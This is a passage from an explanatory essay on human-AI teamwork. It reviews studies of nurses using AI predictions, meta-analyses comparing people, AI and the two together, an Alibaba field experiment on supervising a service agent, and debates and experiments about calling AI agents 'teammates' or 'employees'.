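Attig and colleagues dropped one of their 15 original statements, about whether the partner could recognise that the two had different approaches to the goal. Its results were inconsistent, and the students were less confident answering it than the others. Users apparently can't easily tell whether a partner would notice such a difference. Losing the statement is unfortunate because the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown occurs when nobody notices one.

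The scale measures an impression, and Attig and colleagues say that researchers still need to link its scores to objective results such as errors. Impressions and results can differ. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by the evaluator METR in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they had AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Today's tools are far more capable, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the developers misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason to time people's work as well as ask them about it.

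### Joint activity testing

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, a co-author of the 2004 texts, developed a method that measures results directly. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, by Morey and Rayo, describes it as measuring how the people and the machine perform together as the situation becomes more challenging. Testers choose some cases that the machine handles well, some that it handles moderately well and some that it handles badly, and report the results for each kind separately. The aim is to predict how the people and the machine will cope with situations outside the test.

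Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) applied the method to hospital care in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. According to the developers' own account in AI Frontiers, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with the relevant measurements highlighted, or with both the prediction and the highlights.

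Participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of more than 100% means that participants were more concerned about the other cases than about the emergencies. For example, if nurses without AI rate their concern at an average of 8 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a 100% loss removes the five-point difference, and a 120% loss leaves emergencies rated one point lower than other patients.

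An average would hide the cases in which the AI makes results worse. If the AI made results 60% better in nine cases out of ten and 110% worse in the tenth, the average would still improve by 43%. A hospital that saw only this figure might not learn that its nurses would miss emergencies they would previously have recognised.

Nurses working alone had found some cases easy that the algorithm struggled with, so the two seemed to have complementary strengths. But nurses didn't reliably recognise wrong predictions, and a misleading prediction cancelled out their advantage. The highlights, meant to show nurses the relevant evidence, made no significant difference when added to the predictions. Shown alone, they had a similar but weaker effect than the predictions did. So in this experiment, adding a kind of observability that designers often provide didn't protect people from the machine's mistakes.

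Most participants were students, and they worked from records instead of caring for patients. A study in working hospitals found more favourable results for a different system, CONCERN, an early-warning system that draws on nurses' concerns about their patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that CONCERN shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis by 7.5%. A system can help patients on average and still mislead nurses in particular cases, so this finding is compatible with the laboratory result. The study compared the whole system with usual care, so it doesn't show whether the nurses' contribution to the warnings caused the benefit.

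### Do people and AI do better together?

Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together in hundreds of experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. Their earlier meta-analysis, from 2024, mostly covered older kinds of AI such as classifiers. Both meta-analyses use Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A positive value means that people and AI together did better than the comparison.

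| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

With a *g* of 0.53, a typical result from people working with AI would be better than about 70% of results from people alone. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

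A person working with an AI can do better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone. Suppose the AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the person answers 80. She overrules 12 of the AI's answers, correcting four wrong ones but replacing eight right ones with wrong ones. Together they get 86 right, six more than she would alone but four fewer than the AI would. To do better than the AI, she has to know when it is likely to be wrong, which depends on how predictable it is.

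Results also depend on whether the person or the AI is stronger at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the earlier meta-analysis, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. People who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to accept advice about it. MIT Sloan adds that combinations did comparatively well at creating content in 2024.

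The 2026 result has limits. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and their results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models are probably well behind current ones. Using the better of two measured averages also makes the comparison slightly too demanding, because that average may be higher partly by luck. And people often supervise AI to prevent a rare disaster, which an average score barely reflects, or to take responsibility for a decision, which it doesn't measure. A negative result therefore isn't by itself a reason to remove the person.

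In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann used a different statistical method on data from 667 people and did find that people and AI gained from working together. Skill at working with AI was distinct from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. This fits the idea that prediction has to be mutual, and it suggests that a system's results depend partly on who uses it.

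### What happens when one thing changes?

These averages combine so many tasks and designs that we can learn little from them about any single requirement. Vaccaro and colleagues did find better results where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of the task. But they didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

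Experiments that change only one feature are better evidence, and the few that exist give mixed results for observability. A shared view helped the pairs in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. But the display of assumptions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made little difference to people's final judgments, and the highlights shown to nurses didn't help with misleading predictions. This may be because a picture of the puzzle shows directly whether a piece is in the wrong place, whereas highlights and assumptions show only what the machine based its answer on, so the person still has to work out whether the answer is right.

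People may need feedback on which answers were correct before they can use that kind of information. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 main trials, no practice and no such feedback. Only ten studies gave this feedback in any condition.

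| What participants received | Together, compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The positive estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 24 results, and no single experiment had varied feedback. The pattern is still plausible because, without feedback, a user can't find out which explanations go with wrong answers and so can't learn when to doubt the AI. This would also explain why a typical short experiment might underestimate what an experienced user can achieve.

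Wu and colleagues found that collaboration improved when they adapted models to do more to establish common ground. The best evidence here for directability is the hose script, which wasn't a controlled test. Yan's experiment with standing permission rules suggests that more ways to control an agent don't always lead to better control.

Large experiments on single features are feasible. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes one in which 1,258 people created advertisements with AI agents in a shared workspace. The researchers randomly varied the agents' personalities, had people rate the advertisements, and ran the advertisements on the social network X to measure how often people clicked. Researchers could use the same design to vary whether an agent announces its next step or accepts corrections while it works. They could then measure the quality of the finished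 product as well as users' opinions of the agent.

### Results at work

Field experiments show whether gains carry over to ordinary jobs, although they usually test a whole system. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of customer-support workers who had an AI assistant during their conversations. Productivity rose by 15% overall and by up to 30% for less experienced workers. Highly skilled workers gained almost nothing, and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly. They may have relied on the assistant too much or failed to adapt its suggestions, but the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

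AI also affects how people work with each other. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams with AI performed best. But it also cites research by Schmutz and colleagues, who found that adding AI to a team often reduces coordination, communication and trust. In the paper's own protocol, team members keep talking to one another and share the AI, instead of each using it alone and merging the results.

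*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the workplace study closest to the requirements in this field. In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. The agent handled standard problems, which made up less than 10% of chats. Its supervisors could take over at any time, and a separate algorithm transferred chats to them that seemed likely to fail.

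The agent shortened the average chat and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. But customers gave considerably lower ratings to the kinds of chat that it handled. Workers seemed to benefit in the chats they handled themselves, because they switched away from them less often. Across all chats, service became faster without a material change in quality.

How well a takeover worked depended on why and when it happened. When the algorithm handed over a chat because the problem was beyond the agent's ability, the worker could generally preserve the quality of service. Handovers made because the customer was already frustrated helped less, and workers sent fewer messages and did less to look for information and offer solutions. Workers limited the damage better when they stepped in on their own judgment, before the customer became frustrated.

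Wang and colleagues conclude that timing is central. This resembles the bumpy transfer of control in the icing example. But Alibaba randomised which workers supervised the agent, not when they took over, and the angriest customers may have been harder to satisfy whenever a worker took over. Pay may also have affected the results. Alibaba paid workers by volume for chats that the agent could handle, but pay for other chats also depended on quality. To separate these explanations, the company could keep pay the same and randomly vary how early the algorithm hands a chat over.

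## Is it a mistake to call a machine a teammate?

Many companies now go further than "team player" and call their AI agents teammates or employees. Some critics think these labels are false because a machine lacks something a teammate must have. Others worry more about the effects. They fear that designers will imitate people when they could build something better, that workers will check an agent's output less carefully, and that managers will blame software for mistakes that people should answer for.

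### Collaboration and personal projects

William Clancey, a researcher at NASA, argued in *Roles for Agent Assistants in Field Science* (2004) that a machine can assist people but can't collaborate with them. He based this on two studies of people at work. In one, he analysed recordings of the Apollo 17 astronauts on the Moon, who relied on a colleague in Houston, Bob Parker, to record the numbers of their sample bags, keep track of time and remind them where they had put things. Clancey described Parker's role as an assistant's and thought software could do much of it.

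In the other study, a biologist and a geologist collected rocks together in the Canadian Arctic. The biologist was looking for rocks that organisms could live in, and the geologist was studying the crater they were walking in. When the biologist found a good specimen, the geologist said he wanted it, and the biologist settled for a photograph. Each had his own goals and accommodated the other's.

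Clancey thought a collaborator needs both a perspective of his own and sensitivity to the other person's. He thought these depended on having personal projects, such as a painting, a garden or a research study, through which people develop a sense of who they are and want to be. Carrying out a task for someone else isn't enough. Clancey concluded that a machine without consciousness can't have a personal project, and therefore can't have a joint one.

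Clancey's definition of collaboration also excludes many people. By his definition, someone who restocks a shop's shelves isn't collaborating with the owner, nor are most laboratory assistants with the scientists they work for. He also thought that two drivers in a convoy were only coordinating, or at most cooperating. But Alice and Bob need each other's signals whichever word we use. Parker was only an assistant in Clancey's sense, yet he confirmed bag numbers, warned the astronauts when time was running out and told them about changes of plan. Clancey's argument is a good reason not to call an agent a research collaborator, but an assistant still has to meet most of the four requirements.

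Klein and colleagues sympathized with Clancey's argument and thought few researchers would deny that working with a machine was very different from joint activity among people. But they kept the words "teamwork" and "collaboration" because these concepts could help developers build automation that surprised users less often. They also rejected the advice to make automation barely noticeable, because people need to think of the machine as taking part in the work. For example, a pilot who hardly notices the flight computer has little reason to think about what it will do next.

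Woods and Billings worried that machines are much worse than people at coordination, which also counts against calling a machine a "teammate". Klein and colleagues accepted that this asymmetry would always make human-machine teams difficult to design. When the machine misses a nuance, the person has to make up for it. The word "teammate" can hide this extra work by suggesting that both sides contribute equally to coordination.

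Language models have reduced the asymmetry by letting people explain what they want in ordinary words, but they haven't removed it. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, which used an already fairly old model, people adapted their language to the model more than it adapted to theirs.

### Does the metaphor lead to bad designs?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the teammate metaphor on practical grounds. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2021 book on human-centred AI, he describes a team that designed a rescue robot to send its operators text messages about what its camera saw, when a photo or video would have given them more detail, faster. Shneiderman thinks that designers who picture a teammate tend to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do well, such as searching huge databases, sensing things people can't and displaying a lot of information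 at once. He prefers terms such as "supertool", and "tele-bot" for a device that a person controls from a distance.

He cites several other critics. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass concluded that robots fail as teammates. They argued that calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect it to fill a human role, and that people inevitably react badly when it doesn't. Lionel Robert warned that people may misuse human-like robots because they become attached to them, expect the robots to take responsibility, or misunderstand what the robots are suitable for. Margaret Boden, who studied AI and creativity, said that robots are not people and that only people are responsible agents.

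Klein and colleagues anticipated part of this objection when they warned against copying superfluous features of human teams, as an engineer would by insisting that aeroplanes flap their wings because birds do. Their requirements don't call for a human-like machine. The rescue robot's text messages gave its operators poor observability, so a designer who followed the requirements would also have chosen the video. The winning team at the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which included two of the chapter's authors, had its operator drag a virtual hose across a screen, which is unlike how any human teammate works.

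The two sides therefore disagree less about good design than about whether the word "teammate" helps designers achieve it. One badly designed robot can't settle this, because its designers might have chosen text messages for other reasons. Shneiderman is concerned about designers who take the comparison too literally, but he doesn't object to users calling their computers teammates.

### Whose labour, and whose goals?

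Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, notes that "collaborate" literally means to labour together, and asks whose labour the machine contributes. The programmers and users of ordinary software are easy to identify, but AI also depends on people who label training data, many of them in poor countries. Sarkar cites a *Time* investigation which found that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for work on ChatGPT's toxic-content filters, and that many suffered lasting harm to their mental health. In his view, calling the system a collaborator credits it with skills that came from people like these.

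Sarkar grants that researchers adopted the word with good intentions, as an alternative to predictions that AI would replace people. He recommends calling AI a tool instead, but this wouldn't make the labellers more visible, because his account of an ordinary tool includes only its maker and its user. He accepts that new terminology won't solve the whole problem. Companies could do more by paying these workers properly and publishing who did the work.

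Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023) argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that collaborators have to be roughly equal, or at least behave as if they were, in their capacity for intentional action, moral agency or responsibility. They describe AI systems as heteronomous, meaning that at least one person always chooses a system's goals, even if the system has a lot of freedom in how it pursues them. That person's interests may differ from the user's, and most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employers.

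Suppose a customer-service worker tells her AI "teammate" that she is struggling with the new returns system. A human colleague might keep this to himself. But the company may have set up the agent to report such remarks to her manager, and she can't negotiate this with the agent because the company made the decision. Human employees also work towards goals their employer sets, but they can object, organise or resign.

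An agent can adjust its goals only as far as its owner allows, however capable it is, and this limits any Basic Compact with it. A user who thinks of the agent as a peer may forget to ask who set those limits.

### Is "tool" any better?

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, who developed Coactive Design, based their case for teamwork on interdependence, which doesn't require a machine to resemble a person. A developer needs to know what an agent tested even if it has no name, voice or personality. This is a good defence of the requirements but a weaker one of the word "teammate", because most people won't know the word is meant so narrowly.

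Other researchers think "tool" no longer fits. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, point out that agents can plan a job with many steps, sustain a long interaction and revise their own work. They think people who see an agent as a fixed tool will underuse it. But they concede that AI can't be fully responsible for its actions, which makes it unclear how a team should divide responsibility.

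Lou, Lu and colleagues are more cautious about teamwork in their later paper, *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (2026). They note that an agent may change course as it works and may make weakly supported claims in fluent prose. An update or a new permission can also make the "same" agent behave differently from one session to the next. Human teammates can be unpredictable too, but shared norms and the prospect of having to answer for their actions restrain them. Lou and colleagues warn that a person and an agent may seem to understand each other even when the person has lost effective oversight of the work.

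Their papers show why a hammer is a poor comparison for an agent that works for an hour by itself, but they don't show that "teammate" is the right alternative. Few people would call a guard dog a teammate, though it also works for long periods without instructions.

*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes a third term, "sidekick", from popular fiction. A sidekick does some of the work and also makes the hero's work easier. The paper applies the idea to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and reports that it led to design ideas that earlier approaches would have missed. The term usefully makes clear who is in charge. But a sidekick is usually also a loyal friend, and Shneiderman lists the term among the appealing images that may disappoint users.

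### Can we restate the requirements without mental or social words?

If the four requirements make sense only for a partner with intentions and obligations, critics have a strong case against applying them to machines. We can test whether they do by rewriting each one without describing the machine in mental or social terms. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) similarly recommends writing laws with verbs that describe operations, such as "detect" and "rank", and reserving "decide" for people and institutions.

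| Requirement | Restated for an AI agent | What the new wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | The software notifies the user when it stops, changes its target or fails a check, and marks work as finished only if it has passed the checks | The obligation to report problems that nobody listed in advance |
| Common ground | The software displays the facts and rules its actions depend on, and applies the user's corrections to later steps | What each party takes the other to know |
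| Mutual predictability | Users can forecast the software's actions and errors with a stated accuracy, and it can forecast their requests with a stated accuracy | Very little |
| Mutual directability | The user's input changes the software's actions within a stated time, and the software displays facts that might lead her to change her instructions | The idea that the two negotiate as parties with interests of their own |

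Predictability loses almost nothing, because testers can compare forecasts with what happens. Directability also loses little in practice. When the events manager's budget is cut in half, the software can show her what she can still afford, and she can choose. She isn't really negotiating with the software if it has no interests of its own, because it then has nothing to concede.

Common ground is harder to restate without saying that the software understands the user. An agent's actions may depend on thousands of facts and rules. A complete list would be useless, so the agent has to select the few that the user might not expect. We could describe this as estimating which items she would correct if she saw them, but the task is just as difficult under that description, and language models have so far missed most of what users expected.

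The Basic Compact changes the most. Suppose the conference agent reads that the hotel it has booked will have building work that week. The agent's target hasn't changed and no check has failed, so the restated rule doesn't require a message. A good colleague would mention the building work anyway. We could extend the rule to cover any fact that would make the user change her plans. Testers could then show users what an agent had found and ask which facts they would have wanted to know.

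Even the extended rule doesn't establish that the software *owes* her the information, as the theorists who base compacts on obligation would want. She could reproach a colleague for not telling her about the building work, but not an agent, so the rule should also name a person or company responsible for making it work.

We can therefore state and test most of what the requirements demand of a machine without calling it a teammate. Comparing it to a human colleague still helps us discover those demands. For example, if we ask what a colleague would have done with the A320 pilots' altitude limits, it is obvious that the machine should keep every entry that still applies or announce that it is gone. We can state this rule without social words, but the comparison makes it much easier to think of. Designers can use such comparisons to work out the requirements and still choose a plainer name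 for the product.

### What happens when only the label changes?

Experiments can show whether calling a machine a teammate changes how people behave. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon asked 56 students to rank 12 items by importance for survival in a desert, exchange information about each item with a computer, and then rank the items again. They told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the others that they were individuals working with a "green computer". The researchers also told half of each group that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer.

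The team name had no detectable effect. The shared evaluation made students feel more like part of a team. They also rated the computer's information more highly, although everyone received the same information, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. This supports the view that interdependence matters more than a label. The danger is that feeling like part of a team made people more willing to follow rankings that reflected no knowledge of survival. The software had generated them from each student's own first ranking, so that an item the student ranked second, for example, came fifth.

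In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) varied whether people thought a group member was human or AI. In their game, three people and a program each received 100 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared account. Each of the four then received an equal share of 1.5 times the total. The group did best if everyone contributed, but a player got back only 0.375 tokens for every token she put in, so she did better by keeping her own.

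Among 236 participants, the label made no significant difference to contributions, and the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than five tokens. But players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the program had done. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label might matter more if players could see each member's contribution. An office worker who reviews an agent's report can see what the agent contributed.

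Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested such reviews with human resources and finance managers. Each manager received five job descriptions or budget documents containing deliberate errors. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the managers had 20 minutes for the review. The documents were the same for everyone, but the researchers attributed them to an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee.

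Across the full sample, Wiles and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on any of their main outcomes. They did find effects among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts:

| Outcome | Change when the source was an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool" |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | Down 7 percentage points (about 16%) |
| Requests for further review | Up 22 points (about 44%) |
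| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | Down about 9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | Up about 8 points |

These figures imply that managers caught roughly 44% of the errors when the AI was called a tool and 37% when it was called an employee. The extra requests for review might have led someone else to catch some of the missed errors, but that would have taken more of the organisation's time. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that managers were more careful when they thought a person had done the work than when they thought an AI had, whichever label it was given.

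The results need some caution. Only 23% of the 1,261 managers surveyed, about 290 people, worked in organisations with AI agents on their charts. That leaves fewer than 100 for each label if the groups were equal. These organisations were also more often large firms in technology or finance, and their managers were more enthusiastic about AI, so the experiment can't show that the charts themselves made the label matter.

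The researchers also varied more than the label. Managers who read that they had used a tool may have felt the documents were their own work, while those who read about ALEX-3 were checking somebody else's. To isolate the label's effect, the researchers could have told every manager that another department had run the software, and varied only whether they called it a tool or an employee.

Some accounts make the result sound more general than it was. Boston Consulting Group, which employs several of the researchers, published a summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a related article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026). The summary says that managers in a study of more than 1,200 found 18% fewer errors, but it doesn't mention the subgroup.

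In these experiments, a label alone generally had little effect. People's behaviour changed when they were evaluated together with the computer, and perhaps when their employer had already given AI a formal place in the organisation. Studies of human-like AI more broadly are hard to compare. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* cites a review of 57 studies that defined and measured anthropomorphism in widely different ways. Some researchers use the term for a system's human-like features, and others for the human qualities people believe it has. An agent can have a human name without its user believing that it has a mind.

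### Who answers for mistakes?

Wiles and colleagues describe an "accountability wedge" between whoever people think is responsible and whoever they can hold responsible. One manager told them that his company wouldn't give the AI a poor performance review or withhold a bonus, but that a mistake was still the technology's fault, not the person's. In another organisation, people ask why an agent called Kevin made a mistake. This may help them find a technical fault, but they also need to ask who gave Kevin the job and who checked the result.

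Brookings finds the same problem in the language of policy. A law that says "AI makes a decision" doesn't distinguish between the software that produces a score and the person or institution that acts on it. A rule could specify which contractor uses a face-matching program, who developed it and the threshold for a match, instead of saying that AI verifies someone's identity. Brookings is concerned with human-like descriptions of AI in general, but we can apply its advice to an AI "employee" by writing down who set its task, who approves its work and who can switch it off.

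Even when one person is named as responsible, some failures are not one person's fault. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* argues that people should judge the ethics of a collaboration as a whole, because actions that are right individually can cause harm in combination. For example, an events manager might approve an invitation, assuming the agent will remove people who have unsubscribed. The agent sends it to the full list because it was told that the manager had checked the names. Both followed a reasonable procedure, but nobody checked that the two procedures worked together.

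The remedy is better checks between them, which people have to design. Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies make a particular person responsible for each agent's work and set standards for reviewing it, so that managers can't simply pass documents on. That person also needs enough time and authority to do the job, or they will only be someone to blame when the work goes wrong.

The same record could help a company give credit fairly. If a budget appears under the name ALEX-3, the analyst who wrote its instructions and corrected its figures may get no recognition. The document should also name the people who did this work, although this wouldn't credit the data workers Sarkar is concerned about.

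### "AI teammates" as a product

Companies have begun to use the language of teams and employees to sell and introduce AI. Wiles and colleagues cite Microsoft, which has marketed autonomous agents as a way to "scale your team", and Amazon Connect, which used the phrase "intelligent teammates" in its announcement. The bank BNY Mellon says "digital employees" work on its payments team. An executive at a logistics company told the researchers that its agent was technically an equal member of the team, with a job description and performance targets.

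These words describe the agent's place in a company, or the place its seller wants it to have. A buyer can't learn from them whether the agent reports its failures, keeps following a correction or asks about an unclear instruction. A buyer who wants a team player in the older sense has to test for these behaviors.

The BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's research arm, says leaders hope that presenting AI as an employee will make it feel less foreign to workers, or show investors and customers how ambitious the company is. O'Donnell (*AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, 2026) warns that marketing agents as digital employees may make people worse at spotting errors. This is a reasonable inference from the experiment, but the researchers varied the source of a document and didn't test marketing.

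In the survey, 31% of managers said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. Managers who heard AI described this way, or as a way to automate work, were more optimistic about it and keener to adopt it, but they also worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use it. Managers whose leaders presented AI as a tool were also keen to adopt it but didn't report comparable insecurity. The survey can't show that the words caused these differences, because companies that call AI an employee may also be the ones planning to replace people.
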